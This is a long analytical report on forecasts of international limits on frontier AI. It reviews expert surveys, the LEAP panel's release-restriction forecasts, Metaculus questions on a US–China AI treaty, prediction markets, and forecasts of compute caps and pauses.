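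*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected probabilities of harm, not of international limits, in a three-round Delphi survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible damage on a similar scale. For competition between AI developers or states, the mean estimate was 16.6% if organisations and governments added no further measures against AI risks, and 7% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

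This difference suggests that the experts thought action would help. It doesn't show whether they expected action, because Saeri and colleagues told them to assume it. The scenario also didn't specify the measures, so one expert may have pictured a treaty and another better testing by companies. The experts gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high scores for responsibility across most risks, but those scores were partly about who ought to act.

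*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the most recent survey of people close to this field, has a similar gap. Fifty-nine people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, answered it in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. On policy, the survey asked where the field should spend more resources.

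US–China relations ranked in the top group among 14 sub-fields, alongside policy and governance, advocacy, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% of respondents chose technical AI safety research, although each could pick up to three sub-fields. One respondent wanted "much more" effort on an AI slowdown, pause or moratorium, while agreeing that it was "a heavy lift". This person supported the effort partly because they believed the alternatives were fragile, so their answer did not signal optimism about a pause.

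The sample also represents governance researchers poorly. It includes technical researchers and organisers, and the summit's hosts chose whom to invite. In the discussion below the results, one critic estimated that the invited circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed several other circles, including those around MIRI and the campaign group Pause AI, whose members are unusually committed to stopping AI development. An attendee replied that about half of the listed circles were decently represented. If the pause advocates were among those missing, a future question about a pause could easily understate support for one. The effect of their absence on a forecast is less clear, because people who campaign for a pause may be either unusually hopeful or unusually aware of the obstacles.

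The Institute for Security and Technology likewise asked national-security practitioners to estimate the probability of disaster, but on regulation it asked what they favoured. Of the 42 who completed the survey's cybersecurity section, 93% supported mandatory rules to reduce AI-related cyber risks.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China on what the risks are and which methods of addressing them look most promising. The paper predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but the hope is that they would reveal unexpected agreement across the two countries. Such a survey would help negotiators find common ground. The proposed questions do not cover whether the experts expect negotiations to succeed.

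### Why individual forecasts can't fill the gap

None of the works above gives a named governance researcher's probability that there will be a binding limit by a particular date, though researchers could publish such forecasts without being surveyed. Scher and colleagues say only that their proposed agreement "is not going to be implemented tomorrow", which is compatible with anything from a 1% to a 50% chance of implementation by 2030.

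The numerical estimates that do appear tend to be about catastrophe. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His estimate must include some view of what governments will do, but readers can't tell, for example, whether he expects no international limit or one that fails.

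A larger collection of such statements would not show what the field thinks, because it would include only people who chose to publish their views. If 90 of 100 governance researchers put the chance of a treaty by 2030 at 3% and never published the number, while the other ten put it at 30% and said so in essays about how to get there, the median published forecast would be 30%, ten times the median of the whole group. The published median could also be too low, if hopeful researchers kept quiet and disillusioned ones wrote about why they had given up.

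Advocates also have reason to be careful about what they publish, because a low estimate may discourage supporters and a high one may make the campaign look less urgent. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure. A survey with a known list of invitees also shows how many people did not respond, which was 53% for Räuker and Aird. Published opinions have no such list, and they often refer to different treaties and years.

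LEAP avoids some of these problems, though people from policy and think tanks are only part of its expert panel.

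## Experts and superforecasters answering the same questions

In mid-2026, LEAP's organisers asked experts and superforecasters when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast in each group was a 50% chance of this happening by 2030.

The answer would be yes even if only one government acted, so this figure isn't the probability of an international limit. An earlier LEAP survey covered security and geopolitics, but it is unclear whether it asked about agreements between states.

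### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 with 339 experts on its panel, and plans to run it through 2028. In each round of the survey, or wave, the same panel answers a new set of questions. Respondents give numbers and explain them in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these rationales from the first three waves.

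| Group | Members at launch | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, most of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy and think tanks | 119 | Staff of organisations such as RAND, Brookings and the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Superforecasters | About 60 | People with a record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments |
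| US public | About 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. About 82% of the experts on the launch panel responded, a much higher rate than in the surveys of governance researchers, but these experts had already agreed to take part.

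The policy group is the largest of the four expert groups, with 35% of the experts both at launch and in Wave 2. It includes some AI governance researchers, but the Wave 2 report describes its members as research staff at policy think tanks, so it is a poor substitute for a sample of serving officials. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker from the Forecasting Research Institute says that US national-security practitioners have been "very difficult to reach in the past".

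### Why identical wording helps

LEAP offers the cleanest available comparison between experts and generalist forecasters because its three groups answer questions with the same wording, dates and resolution criteria in the same few weeks. Any difference between the groups' answers must therefore come from the people in them, such as what they know, how they expect governments to behave, or which of them chose to reply.

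People can still read the same words differently. Wave 2 asked for the probability that AI would solve, or "substantially assist in solving", one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard math problems. Respondents with high forecasts tended to count anything that meaningfully sped up the research as assistance, while those with low forecasts tended to require a contribution that mathematicians could not have made without AI. Some of their disagreement was therefore about what would count as substantial assistance, and the word "restrict" is similarly open to interpretation.

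Experts and superforecasters don't always agree. In Wave 2, the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of the sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while the median expert expected 25% and the median member of the public 15%. So LEAP doesn't automatically produce matching forecasts like those for a release restriction. Those forecasts are still weaker evidence than they look, because 50% is the natural answer for someone who has no idea and 2030 is a round date.

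Past accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group. For an earlier tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists in risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. None of those questions ran for more than about three years, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2030 and almost no evidence about forecasts for 2034.

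### When a government will restrict a release

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the main results. The median expert put the chance of a release restriction at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also put it at 50% by 2030, but the post doesn't give superforecasters' medians for 2028 or 2034, so the two groups may have differed on those dates.

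The question was when a restriction would happen, and the probabilities are all multiples of 25%. Respondents were therefore probably given the probabilities and named a year for each, rather than given years and asked for probabilities. If so, about half of the experts thought a restriction had at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030.

These figures imply a fairly steady yearly chance of a first restriction, given none before. If "by 2028" means by the start of 2028, and likewise for the other dates, that chance averages about 17% a year until 2028, 18% a year in 2028 and 2029, and 16% a year from 2030 to 2033. If the dates mean the end of the year, the first figure falls to about 11% and the other two stay the same. Each median may come from a different person, so it's possible that nobody holds exactly this view, but the group as a whole did not expect governments to suddenly act in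 2030.

A median of 50% can come from a panel in which everyone is unsure, or from one in which half are confident that governments will act and half that they won't. LEAP's experts usually fall between the two. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and their disagreement with one another each accounted for roughly half of the variation in their answers. In Wave 2, for example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. The Wave 9 post does not include the spread of answers on release restrictions.

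It also gives no separate figure on this question for the public or for the policy group. The policy figure would be especially useful because that group knows the most about governments, and its members could be much more sceptical or much more confident than the overall median. Suppose the policy group made up 35% of the experts who answered, as in Wave 2, and all of them put the chance by 2030 below 50%. The median for all experts could still be 50% if about 23% of the other experts also put it below 50%.

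The first three waves offer some indirect evidence that they are neither. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on the forecasts that had a clear bearing on AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But experts who agree about AI progress may still disagree about government action. For example, a think-tank researcher and a computer scientist may expect the same systems in 2030 but disagree about whether the White House would let a company release them.

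The public's forecast of a restriction is even harder to guess. In the same wave, the public's median forecast of a major AI-caused harm event by 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. People who expect less harm might expect governments to have less reason to step in. But if they also think governments are quick to ban things, their forecast of a restriction could be higher than the experts'.

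### The reasons for early and late dates

Before the survey, Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model from general release. Forecasters who expected an early restriction took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to intervene. Those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action. Both readings can be correct, since a model may be dangerous enough to justify a government order that never comes because the company has already withheld it.

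Someone may give a restriction only a 20% chance by 2030 because they think AI will not be very dangerous by then, governments will be too weak to act, or companies will be careful. Careful companies could keep as many models off the market as an official ban would. A private request from officials might also delay a release without leaving a public order that could count towards the forecast.

The early forecasters also pointed to Article 93 of the EU's AI Act as the earliest plausible trigger. The article, which was due to take effect in August 2026, lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This makes an early date possible, but officials may leave a new power unused for years, especially if using it means keeping a popular product from their own citizens and businesses.

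The late forecasters replied that governments typically regulate how people deploy and use a technology, and seldom block its release in advance. This is a sensible base rate for most software, but it is less persuasive for a model that could cause serious harm within days of its release, because officials would have little time to learn from its use.

The institute's summary does not say how many forecasters gave each reason, so a memorable argument may represent only a few of them.

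### Why the June directive did not count

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not meet its resolution criteria, because the question required the government to restrict a model's release and Anthropic had already released both models.

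The distinction is narrow, but it follows from the wording. A forecaster who expected the US government to cut off a large share of a frontier model's users in 2026 was right about the government's willingness to intervene, but still gets no credit. If the order had come before the release, the institute would have faced the harder questions of whether a release that Americans could still access counted as an unrestricted public release, and whether an export-control order counted as a measure taken on safety grounds.

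The directive showed that Washington could move quickly against a leading model, as the early forecasters expected. But the government acted on a model that was already in use, as the late forecasters said governments usually do. Export controls, which the US government used, do not appear in the institute's summary of either side's reasons.

When they answered, none of the Wave 9 respondents knew about the directive, the July and August incidents, or the September and November summits.

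LEAP could measure how much these events changed people's minds by asking the question again, as it has done with another question. In Waves 1 and 8 it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards rank as a 7 and electricity as an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of those who took part both times. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. Most participants (74%) gave a second answer within one point of their first. A similar comparison for release restrictions would show whether the two groups responded to the June directive in the same way.

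### From a national restriction to an international limit

A government can restrict a release without an agreement with another state. The European Commission might use an existing EU law to keep one model off the market in 27 countries, which would put no new duty on any state to limit AI. The developer could still sell the model elsewhere, use it internally, including for its own research, and train a successor. A restriction on release is therefore much weaker than a compute cap or an enforced pause on training.

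An international limit could also exist without any of the three governments in LEAP's question restricting a release. If the United States and China agreed to a low compute cap, companies might never train the models that governments would otherwise want to block. The 50% is therefore not an upper bound on the probability of an international limit.

The question also leaves out China, whose consent a US–China limit would require. If the Chinese government blocked every new model from its own companies, the answer would still be no.

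A national restriction could still make an international agreement more likely. A government that blocks a release has decided that safety is worth some commercial loss, and it must have officials who can judge which models are too dangerous. Once it has restricted its own companies, it also has a reason to want foreign competitors restricted, so it may prefer a treaty to acting alone.

The June directive shows how a restriction might make a treaty less likely. It barred foreigners but let American users keep access, so it did nothing to assure other countries that the United States was limiting itself. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a measure as an attempt to preserve an American lead and become less willing to accept limits of their own. When a government blocks a release, a forecaster should therefore check whom it blocked before raising her estimate for a treaty.

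A government's restriction on a release could raise the chance of a binding international limit and still leave it unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives such a limit a 10% chance by 2030 if one of the three governments restricts a release by then, and a 2% chance if none does. If she thinks a restriction has a 50% chance, her overall forecast for the limit is 6%. Learning that a restriction had happened would raise it to only 10%. These numbers are invented, and LEAP's Wave 9 post doesn't include an estimate of how the two events are related.

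### Whether LEAP has asked about agreements

LEAP has covered many subjects, and only some of them leave room for a question about international limits.

| Wave | Known date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began June 2025 | General predictions about AI progress |
| 2 | Surveyed August to September 2025 | Science and medicine |
| 3 | Surveyed in 2025 | Adoption and social impact |
| 4 | Published before Wave 5 | AI research and development |
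| 5 | Published 23 February 2026 | Probably security and geopolitics |
| 6 | Surveyed by May 2026 | Probably economic effects |
| 7 | Surveyed by May 2026 | Probably robotics |
| 8 | Surveyed April to May 2026 | Long-term capabilities and impact |
| 9 | Surveyed May to June 2026 | Major risks |

Wave 5 is the most likely to include a question about agreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4, on AI research and development. The institute's post on Wave 8 lists the recent subjects as robotics, economic effects, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development. If that list runs from Wave 7 back to Wave 4, Wave 5 covered security and geopolitics.

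It is unclear whether the wave on that subject included any question on international limits. Its questions could have covered US–China cooperation, treaties or controls on computing power, but could equally have covered cyberattacks, military spending and the balance of chip production. The wave's existence is therefore not evidence of what the panel expects of such limits.

The only Wave 5 result with known figures concerns ForecastBench, which tests how accurately AI systems forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. The institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group in its blog post. But many respondents who gave early dates argued that beating the benchmark would mean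 little, because the test includes many questions on weather, sport and financial data, and because repeated attempts by many AI systems make it more likely that one succeeds by luck.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to play down an AI victory, but its criticism still helps in interpreting the Wave 9 forecast. A person may expect a government to restrict a release by 2028 because she thinks a brief, symbolic delay to one minor model would count. Without her rationale, readers might mistake her early date for confidence that governments will seriously limit AI.

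The known results from other waves include no forecast of an agreement between states. The five questions in Wave 2 covered science, electricity use and the limitations of AI systems. Wave 8 included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. A treaty might be one of the obstacles, but the answers would not show how likely governments are to sign one. In Wave 9, the only published result about a government limiting AI is the one on restricting releases.

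The institute rewrote its description of one early result after critics pointed out a mistake. It had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but respondents had predicted what share of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. The mistake does not affect the release forecast, which depends on what governments do, not on how panelists vote.

The institute announced that Wave 10 would cover the benefits of AI, but one web search found no report on it. LEAP completed nine waves in its first year and at that pace could have run another four by December 2026. Any of those four could have included questions about international agreements, and their respondents would have known about the June directive and perhaps the US–China talks.

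## Forecasts of a US–China AI treaty

A small group of Metaculus users has been forecasting a US–China AI treaty since March 2024. In November 2025 they gave a 17% chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development in 2030. They gave 26% for 2035 and 36% for 2040.

These are the latest available figures, so they can't show whether the incidents and summits of 2026 changed the forecasts. They also come from a very small group of forecasters, 22 as of August 2025.

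### What would count as a treaty

In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), users estimate the chance, for 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040, that the two countries will "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". The title does not define "treaty", "controls" or "monitors". The ordinary meaning of these words settles some of the doubtful cases below, and detailed resolution criteria could settle others.

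A state becomes party to a treaty when it has agreed to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Signing alone is usually not enough. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and nearly three decades later neither had ratified it. A joint declaration is even further from a treaty than a signature is. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

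"Treaty" also has a narrower meaning in US law than in international law. A US president can make an executive agreement that binds the country internationally without the two-thirds Senate vote the Constitution requires for a treaty. A forecaster who counts only Senate-approved treaties should give a much lower probability than one who also counts executive agreements.

The Metaculus question does not require a bilateral treaty. A United Nations convention with 100 members would count if both the United States and China belonged to it. A question about an AI treaty in 2026 on the play-money site Manifold (2025) instead required a legally binding text with at least three signatories. A treaty between only the United States and China would therefore count on Metaculus but not on Manifold, and one among three small states would count only on Manifold.

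The wording is "controls or monitors", so a treaty that monitored AI development without limiting it would count. The compute cap and halt that Scher and colleagues drafted would also count if both countries joined. These forecasters therefore could not consistently give more than 17% to a US–China treaty that restricts AI development in 2030. A treaty that only kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions would probably not count, since it would govern how states use AI and not how anyone develops it.

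### How the forecast has moved

Metaculus also has a nearly identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, in which users estimate the chance that the US and China will have signed such a treaty before each year. Both questions appear on *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page of 11 AI questions that had two followers in 2025.

| Question | Date of reading | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | Forecasters |
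|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% | Unknown |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% | Unknown |
| Party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% | Unknown | 22 |
| Party to a treaty | November 2025 | 17% | 26% | 36% | Unknown |
| Treaty signed | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% | Unknown |
| Treaty signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
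| Treaty signed | August 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |

The Metaculus forecast for the US and China being party to an AI treaty in 2030 barely moved between October 2024 (20%) and July 2025 (19%), then fell to 16% in August. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which emphasises American dominance, at about the time of the drop. The plan may explain it, but there are so few forecasters that two or three people changing their minds for unrelated reasons might also explain it.

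The forecast for signature fell much further. Metaculus recorded 70% for 2040 in December and 71% in January, but 50% by August. Over the same months the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 26. The newcomers may have been more sceptical, which could have lowered the figure a long way even if none of the original 19 changed their view.

In August 2025, the crowd forecasts for 2030 were 26% for a signature and 16% for full membership. Anyone who held both views would be giving the two countries about a 62% chance of ratifying in time if they sign. That looks optimistic given the history of the test-ban treaty. But the two forecasts may come from partly different groups of people, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

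### What the dates imply

"In 2030" could mean at any time during the year or on a particular day. Metaculus resolved the 2025 part of the question as No on 1 January 2025, which it could not have done if a treaty later that year would have counted. Each figure therefore seems to describe the situation at the start of its year. The question's closing date of 1 January 2040 fits this reading.

The figures are therefore not strictly cumulative. If a treaty took effect in 2031 and the United States left it in 2034, the answer would be No for both 2030 and 2035. The question about signing uses "before", so its figures are cumulative.

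Readers can still work out a yearly chance for the main question by assuming that neither country would leave a treaty after joining. In August 2025 the community gave 16% for the start of 2030 and 25% for the start of 2035. The 16% implies a chance of almost 4% a year from August 2025 to the start of 2030. If there is no treaty by then, the forecasts imply a chance of (25 − 16) / (100 − 16), or about 11%, over the next five years, which is roughly 2% a year.

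The November figures show a similar pattern, with an annual chance of about 4.4% until 2030, 2.3% in the early 2030s and 2.9% in the late 2030s. The August figures for signature imply an annual chance of nearly 7% at first and about 4% after that.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the two governments would ever accept a treaty should lose confidence as the years pass without one. This could explain why the yearly chance falls even though AI presumably becomes more powerful and more alarming. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the governments are open to a treaty, with a 10% chance of concluding one each year, or closed to it, with no chance. Her estimate for the next year is then 5%. After five years without a treaty, she should think they were probably closed all along, and her estimate for the following year falls to 3.7%.

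The 2026 figures are missing, but the same arithmetic gives a baseline for them. A forecaster who gave a treaty a 17% chance in November 2025, and then learned only that another year had passed without one, should have lowered that to about 13% by December 2026. If the community forecast is still 17%, forecasters now think a treaty in the remaining years is more likely than they did before.

The US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, but a dialogue can continue for years without leading to a treaty. In August 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicted a process that would take at least one to two years and would not end in a single bilateral arms-control treaty. Before the Washington summit, The Standard's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026) judged that an agreement to slow development was probably out of reach.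 A forecaster who shared these views could have welcomed the dialogue without raising her forecast for a treaty.

### How Metaculus turns forecasts into one number

Metaculus usually keeps only each user's latest forecast and takes a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. It orders the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. The community forecast is the point with half the total weight on either side.

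With 22 forecasters, the newest forecast gets about 40 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest five together get just over half of the total weight. If those five are all 10%, the community forecast is 10%, whatever the other 17 forecasters think. This weighting makes the community forecast respond quickly to news, but it also gives the most recent forecasters great influence on a question with few participants.

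Metaculus' *Will diplomatic engagement between the U.S. and China on nuclear risk reduction* (2025), by contrast, used an unweighted method and allowed bots to take part, so some of its 100 "forecasters" may have been bots. There is no sign that bots took part in the treaty question, but the forecaster count doesn't rule them out.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), Metaculus has also calculated a separate forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, that gives more weight to users with better records. It also hires a team of professional forecasters for some projects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a comparison in which AI systems were approaching the accuracy of the ordinary community forecast by May 2026 but were still far behind the professionals, so the professionals must have been well ahead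 of the community too. That comparison covers many questions, most of them presumably much shorter-term than this one, and a typical question has more than 22 forecasters.

The forecasters in such a crowd are self-selected. People who find a page about the future of AI probably know more about the technology than most, and may worry about it more. They are less likely to know how the Senate handles treaties or how Beijing negotiates them. The treaty question attracted little interest even on this page, where 140 people forecast whether humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The treaty figures are reasonable evidence that informed enthusiasts consider a treaty unlikely but far from impossible, though they can't support an argument that depends on the difference between 16% and 20%.

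### Why distant questions reward accuracy weakly

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100. The community scored 98.2 on the 2025 part of the treaty question, slightly below the score of about 98.6 that a constant forecast of 1% would have received.

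The 2030 part will be a harder test, but still a poor one. Suppose one user gives a treaty a 17% chance and another gives it 5%, and neither changes their forecast. If the two countries have no treaty when 2030 begins, the users earn about 73 and 93 points respectively. If there is a treaty, they lose about 156 and 332. Both users think no treaty is more likely, so the second will probably score higher even if 17% was the better estimate. It takes many resolved questions to show which user forecasts better, and a question about a treaty in 2040 adds one result after 16 years.

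Long delays also give users less reason to update their forecasts. Instead of studying arms-control history, a user could forecast next month's elections and learn her score within weeks. Some of the 22 users may have entered a forecast in 2024 and never revisited it.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative reduces the problem of outdated forecasts on its questions about the next six months, such as whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon, by having each forecast expire after a month unless the user renews it. Its *Forecasted Questions*, a record of one member's forecasts in December 2025, includes AI questions on export controls, federal legislation and the size of training runs, but none on a treaty. The site may have had a treaty question that this member skipped.

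### Other Metaculus questions about agreements

The closest thing to a 2026 forecast comes from a larger group of 144 forecasters, who gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would "reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029". The question was listed with that figure in June 2026 among the related questions on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*.

An agreement that only monitored development would not satisfy that wording, although "agreement" could include something less formal than a treaty. The deadline is also a year earlier. If the yearly chance is constant, a 9% chance by the start of 2029 implies about 12% by the start of 2030. That is close to the smaller crowd's 17%, given that its question also covered monitoring. Both figures predate the July incidents and the September summit.

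Forecasts can be much higher when neither the US nor China has to take part. In July 2026, 86 Metaculus users gave a 35% chance that a new international organisation focused on AI safety would be established before 2029 with at least three G7 countries participating. Such a body might only publish research, so the forecast is weak evidence about binding limits. Metaculus lists possible US opposition to safety agreements as a factor lowering the probability, but US opposition to international oversight as one raising it. The second label may be an error, or its author may have thought that other G7 members would organise without the US.

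In Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, eleven users put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok, a Chinese-owned app, or forced its sale, and at 5% if it did neither. Metaculus resolved the ban-or-sale condition as Yes and the treaty as No, then annulled the 5% forecast because its condition never arose. The gap between the forecasts suggests that these users thought a treaty less likely when the two countries were fighting over technology.

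### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 17 cents, the market's implied probability is 17%. Traders who think the chance is higher can buy shares, which pushes the price up. Prediction markets work well when many people have money at stake, but that has not been true of any known market on a US–China AI agreement.

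Manifold users bet with play money. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* showed a 6% chance, down from 9% three days earlier, that at least the United States and China would agree before 2027 to restrict frontier AI research to reduce extinction risks. Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* covers a US–China treaty that involves features built into AI chips, and its *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) covers a joint commitment on testing. The one real-money contract was on Polymarket, and Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* records its terms and trading.

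| Platform and date | What has to happen | Implied chance | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, March 2026 | The US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027 | 9%, then 6% | 6 traders, then 10 |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Both sign an AI development treaty, "potentially non-binding", that involves chip features by 2030 | 34% | 3 traders, 40 units of play money |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Both commit to a shared safety benchmark or evaluation framework by the end of 2027 | 25% | No traders |
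| Polymarket, May 2026 | The Trump administration announces a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May 2026 | Unknown | 7 traders, $72 |

The 34% forecast for a treaty comes from only three people, and the question's creator would accept a non-binding document. The forecast therefore gives no reason to change an estimate of how likely a binding limit is.

The 25% figure is even less reliable as a forecast, because the market had no traders and the figure can only be its opening price. An automated system wrote the question from a research paper and put the chance at 7% in its accompanying analysis.

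That market's conditions, however, are unusually precise. The two governments must publish a joint or coordinated statement, senior officials must endorse it, and it must name a specific framework or set out the technical basis for a new one. Even an agreement to recognise each other's separate standards would not meet these conditions, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected from the Shenzhen summit would fall well short of them.

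The Polymarket contract set a far lower bar, requiring only a formal announcement of a dialogue. The two governments agreed on a channel in September, four months after the contract's deadline. A brief search found no market on an AI treaty at Kalshi, a US exchange where traders also use real money.

Even in a busier market, prices for distant dates would be unreliable. Suppose "yes" shares on a treaty by the start of 2030 trade at 17 cents in December 2026, and a trader is confident that the probability is 10%. She can buy "no" shares for 83 cents each that she estimates are worth 90 cents. Her expected profit is about 8% over three years, or 2.6% a year, before any fees or interest. She might earn more from a savings account, so she has little reason to correct the price.

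## Forecasts of compute caps, pauses and military limits

Forecasters have given a 5% chance that an international pause on AI development will be in effect at the start of 2028, and a 23% to 29% chance that one will happen by the early or mid-2030s. The forecast chance of a treaty limiting autonomous weapons by about January 2030 is 33%. Public forecasts of compute caps seem to cover only a cap in one country, not one that several states agree on.

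Many of these figures can't bear much weight. The 23%, for instance, comes from a market in which nine people had bet play money.

### The AI Pathways workshop

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results of a two-day workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in 2023 on which policies would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. About 20 people took part, some of them Metaculus's professional forecasters and the rest specialists in AI or AI policy. On average only five or six answered each question, and Aldred warns that the median forecasts have "low to moderate resilience", meaning that a little more information might have changed them.

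| Outcome | Deadline | Median forecast, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on computing capacity | By 2027 | 15% |
| Required reporting of large training runs | By 2026 | 15% |
| Compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used | By 2028 | 7% |
| The US and China sign a treaty requiring mutual transparency over large training runs | By 2030 | 16% |
| The US president publicly opposes AI racing | By 2025 | 8.5% |
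| The Chinese president publicly opposes AI racing | By 2025 | 5% |

Only the transparency treaty would be an agreement between states, and it would reveal large training runs without limiting them. Aldred presents the hardware measures as possible US policies, so the 15% for computing capacity is a forecast of a national cap. If "by 2027" means by the start of that year, the period for that forecast ends within weeks.

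The forecast for reporting looks too low in hindsight. Less than six months after the workshop's results came out, President Biden ordered US developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Aldred does not give the forecast's resolution criteria, so it is unclear whether the order would have counted. Still, it shows that a government can quickly adopt a measure that a small group of informed people thought unlikely.

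Participants also gave US compute restrictions by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if none did. To count, a disaster only had to lead a head of state or another top official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants thought such a catastrophe was 80% likely by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' respondents likewise expected an accident to bring governments together, but the workshop's participants thought US restrictions by 2025 were unlikely even after a disaster.

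A cap might also leave more companies at the frontier, all of which an international limit would have to cover. Participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 at 68% with compute restrictions and 51% without, partly because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the workshop's median forecast of just four developers at the forefront of transformative AI, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

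The organisers also imagined four versions of the world in 2030, and Aldred gives no probability for any of them. For one of these, "The Pause Perdures", participants filled in a story where terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries. The United States then leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first but complies because its access to AI chips depends on joining. The participants wrote this to show how a lasting pause could come about, not to forecast a treaty.

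The story's compute ceiling is 10,000 times higher than the one Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. In the story, China is also at least five years behind the frontier and has not yet matched GPT-4, whereas Scher and colleagues put the gap at around six months. A country about six months behind would probably demand more than access to chips.

### Compute caps since the workshop

The longest-running question is Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022). In December 2024 the community forecast was 41.9%, from 101 forecasters, with a range of 22% to 60%. By June 2026 it was 39.9%, with only five more forecasters. A 40% chance by 2050 works out to only about 2% a year.

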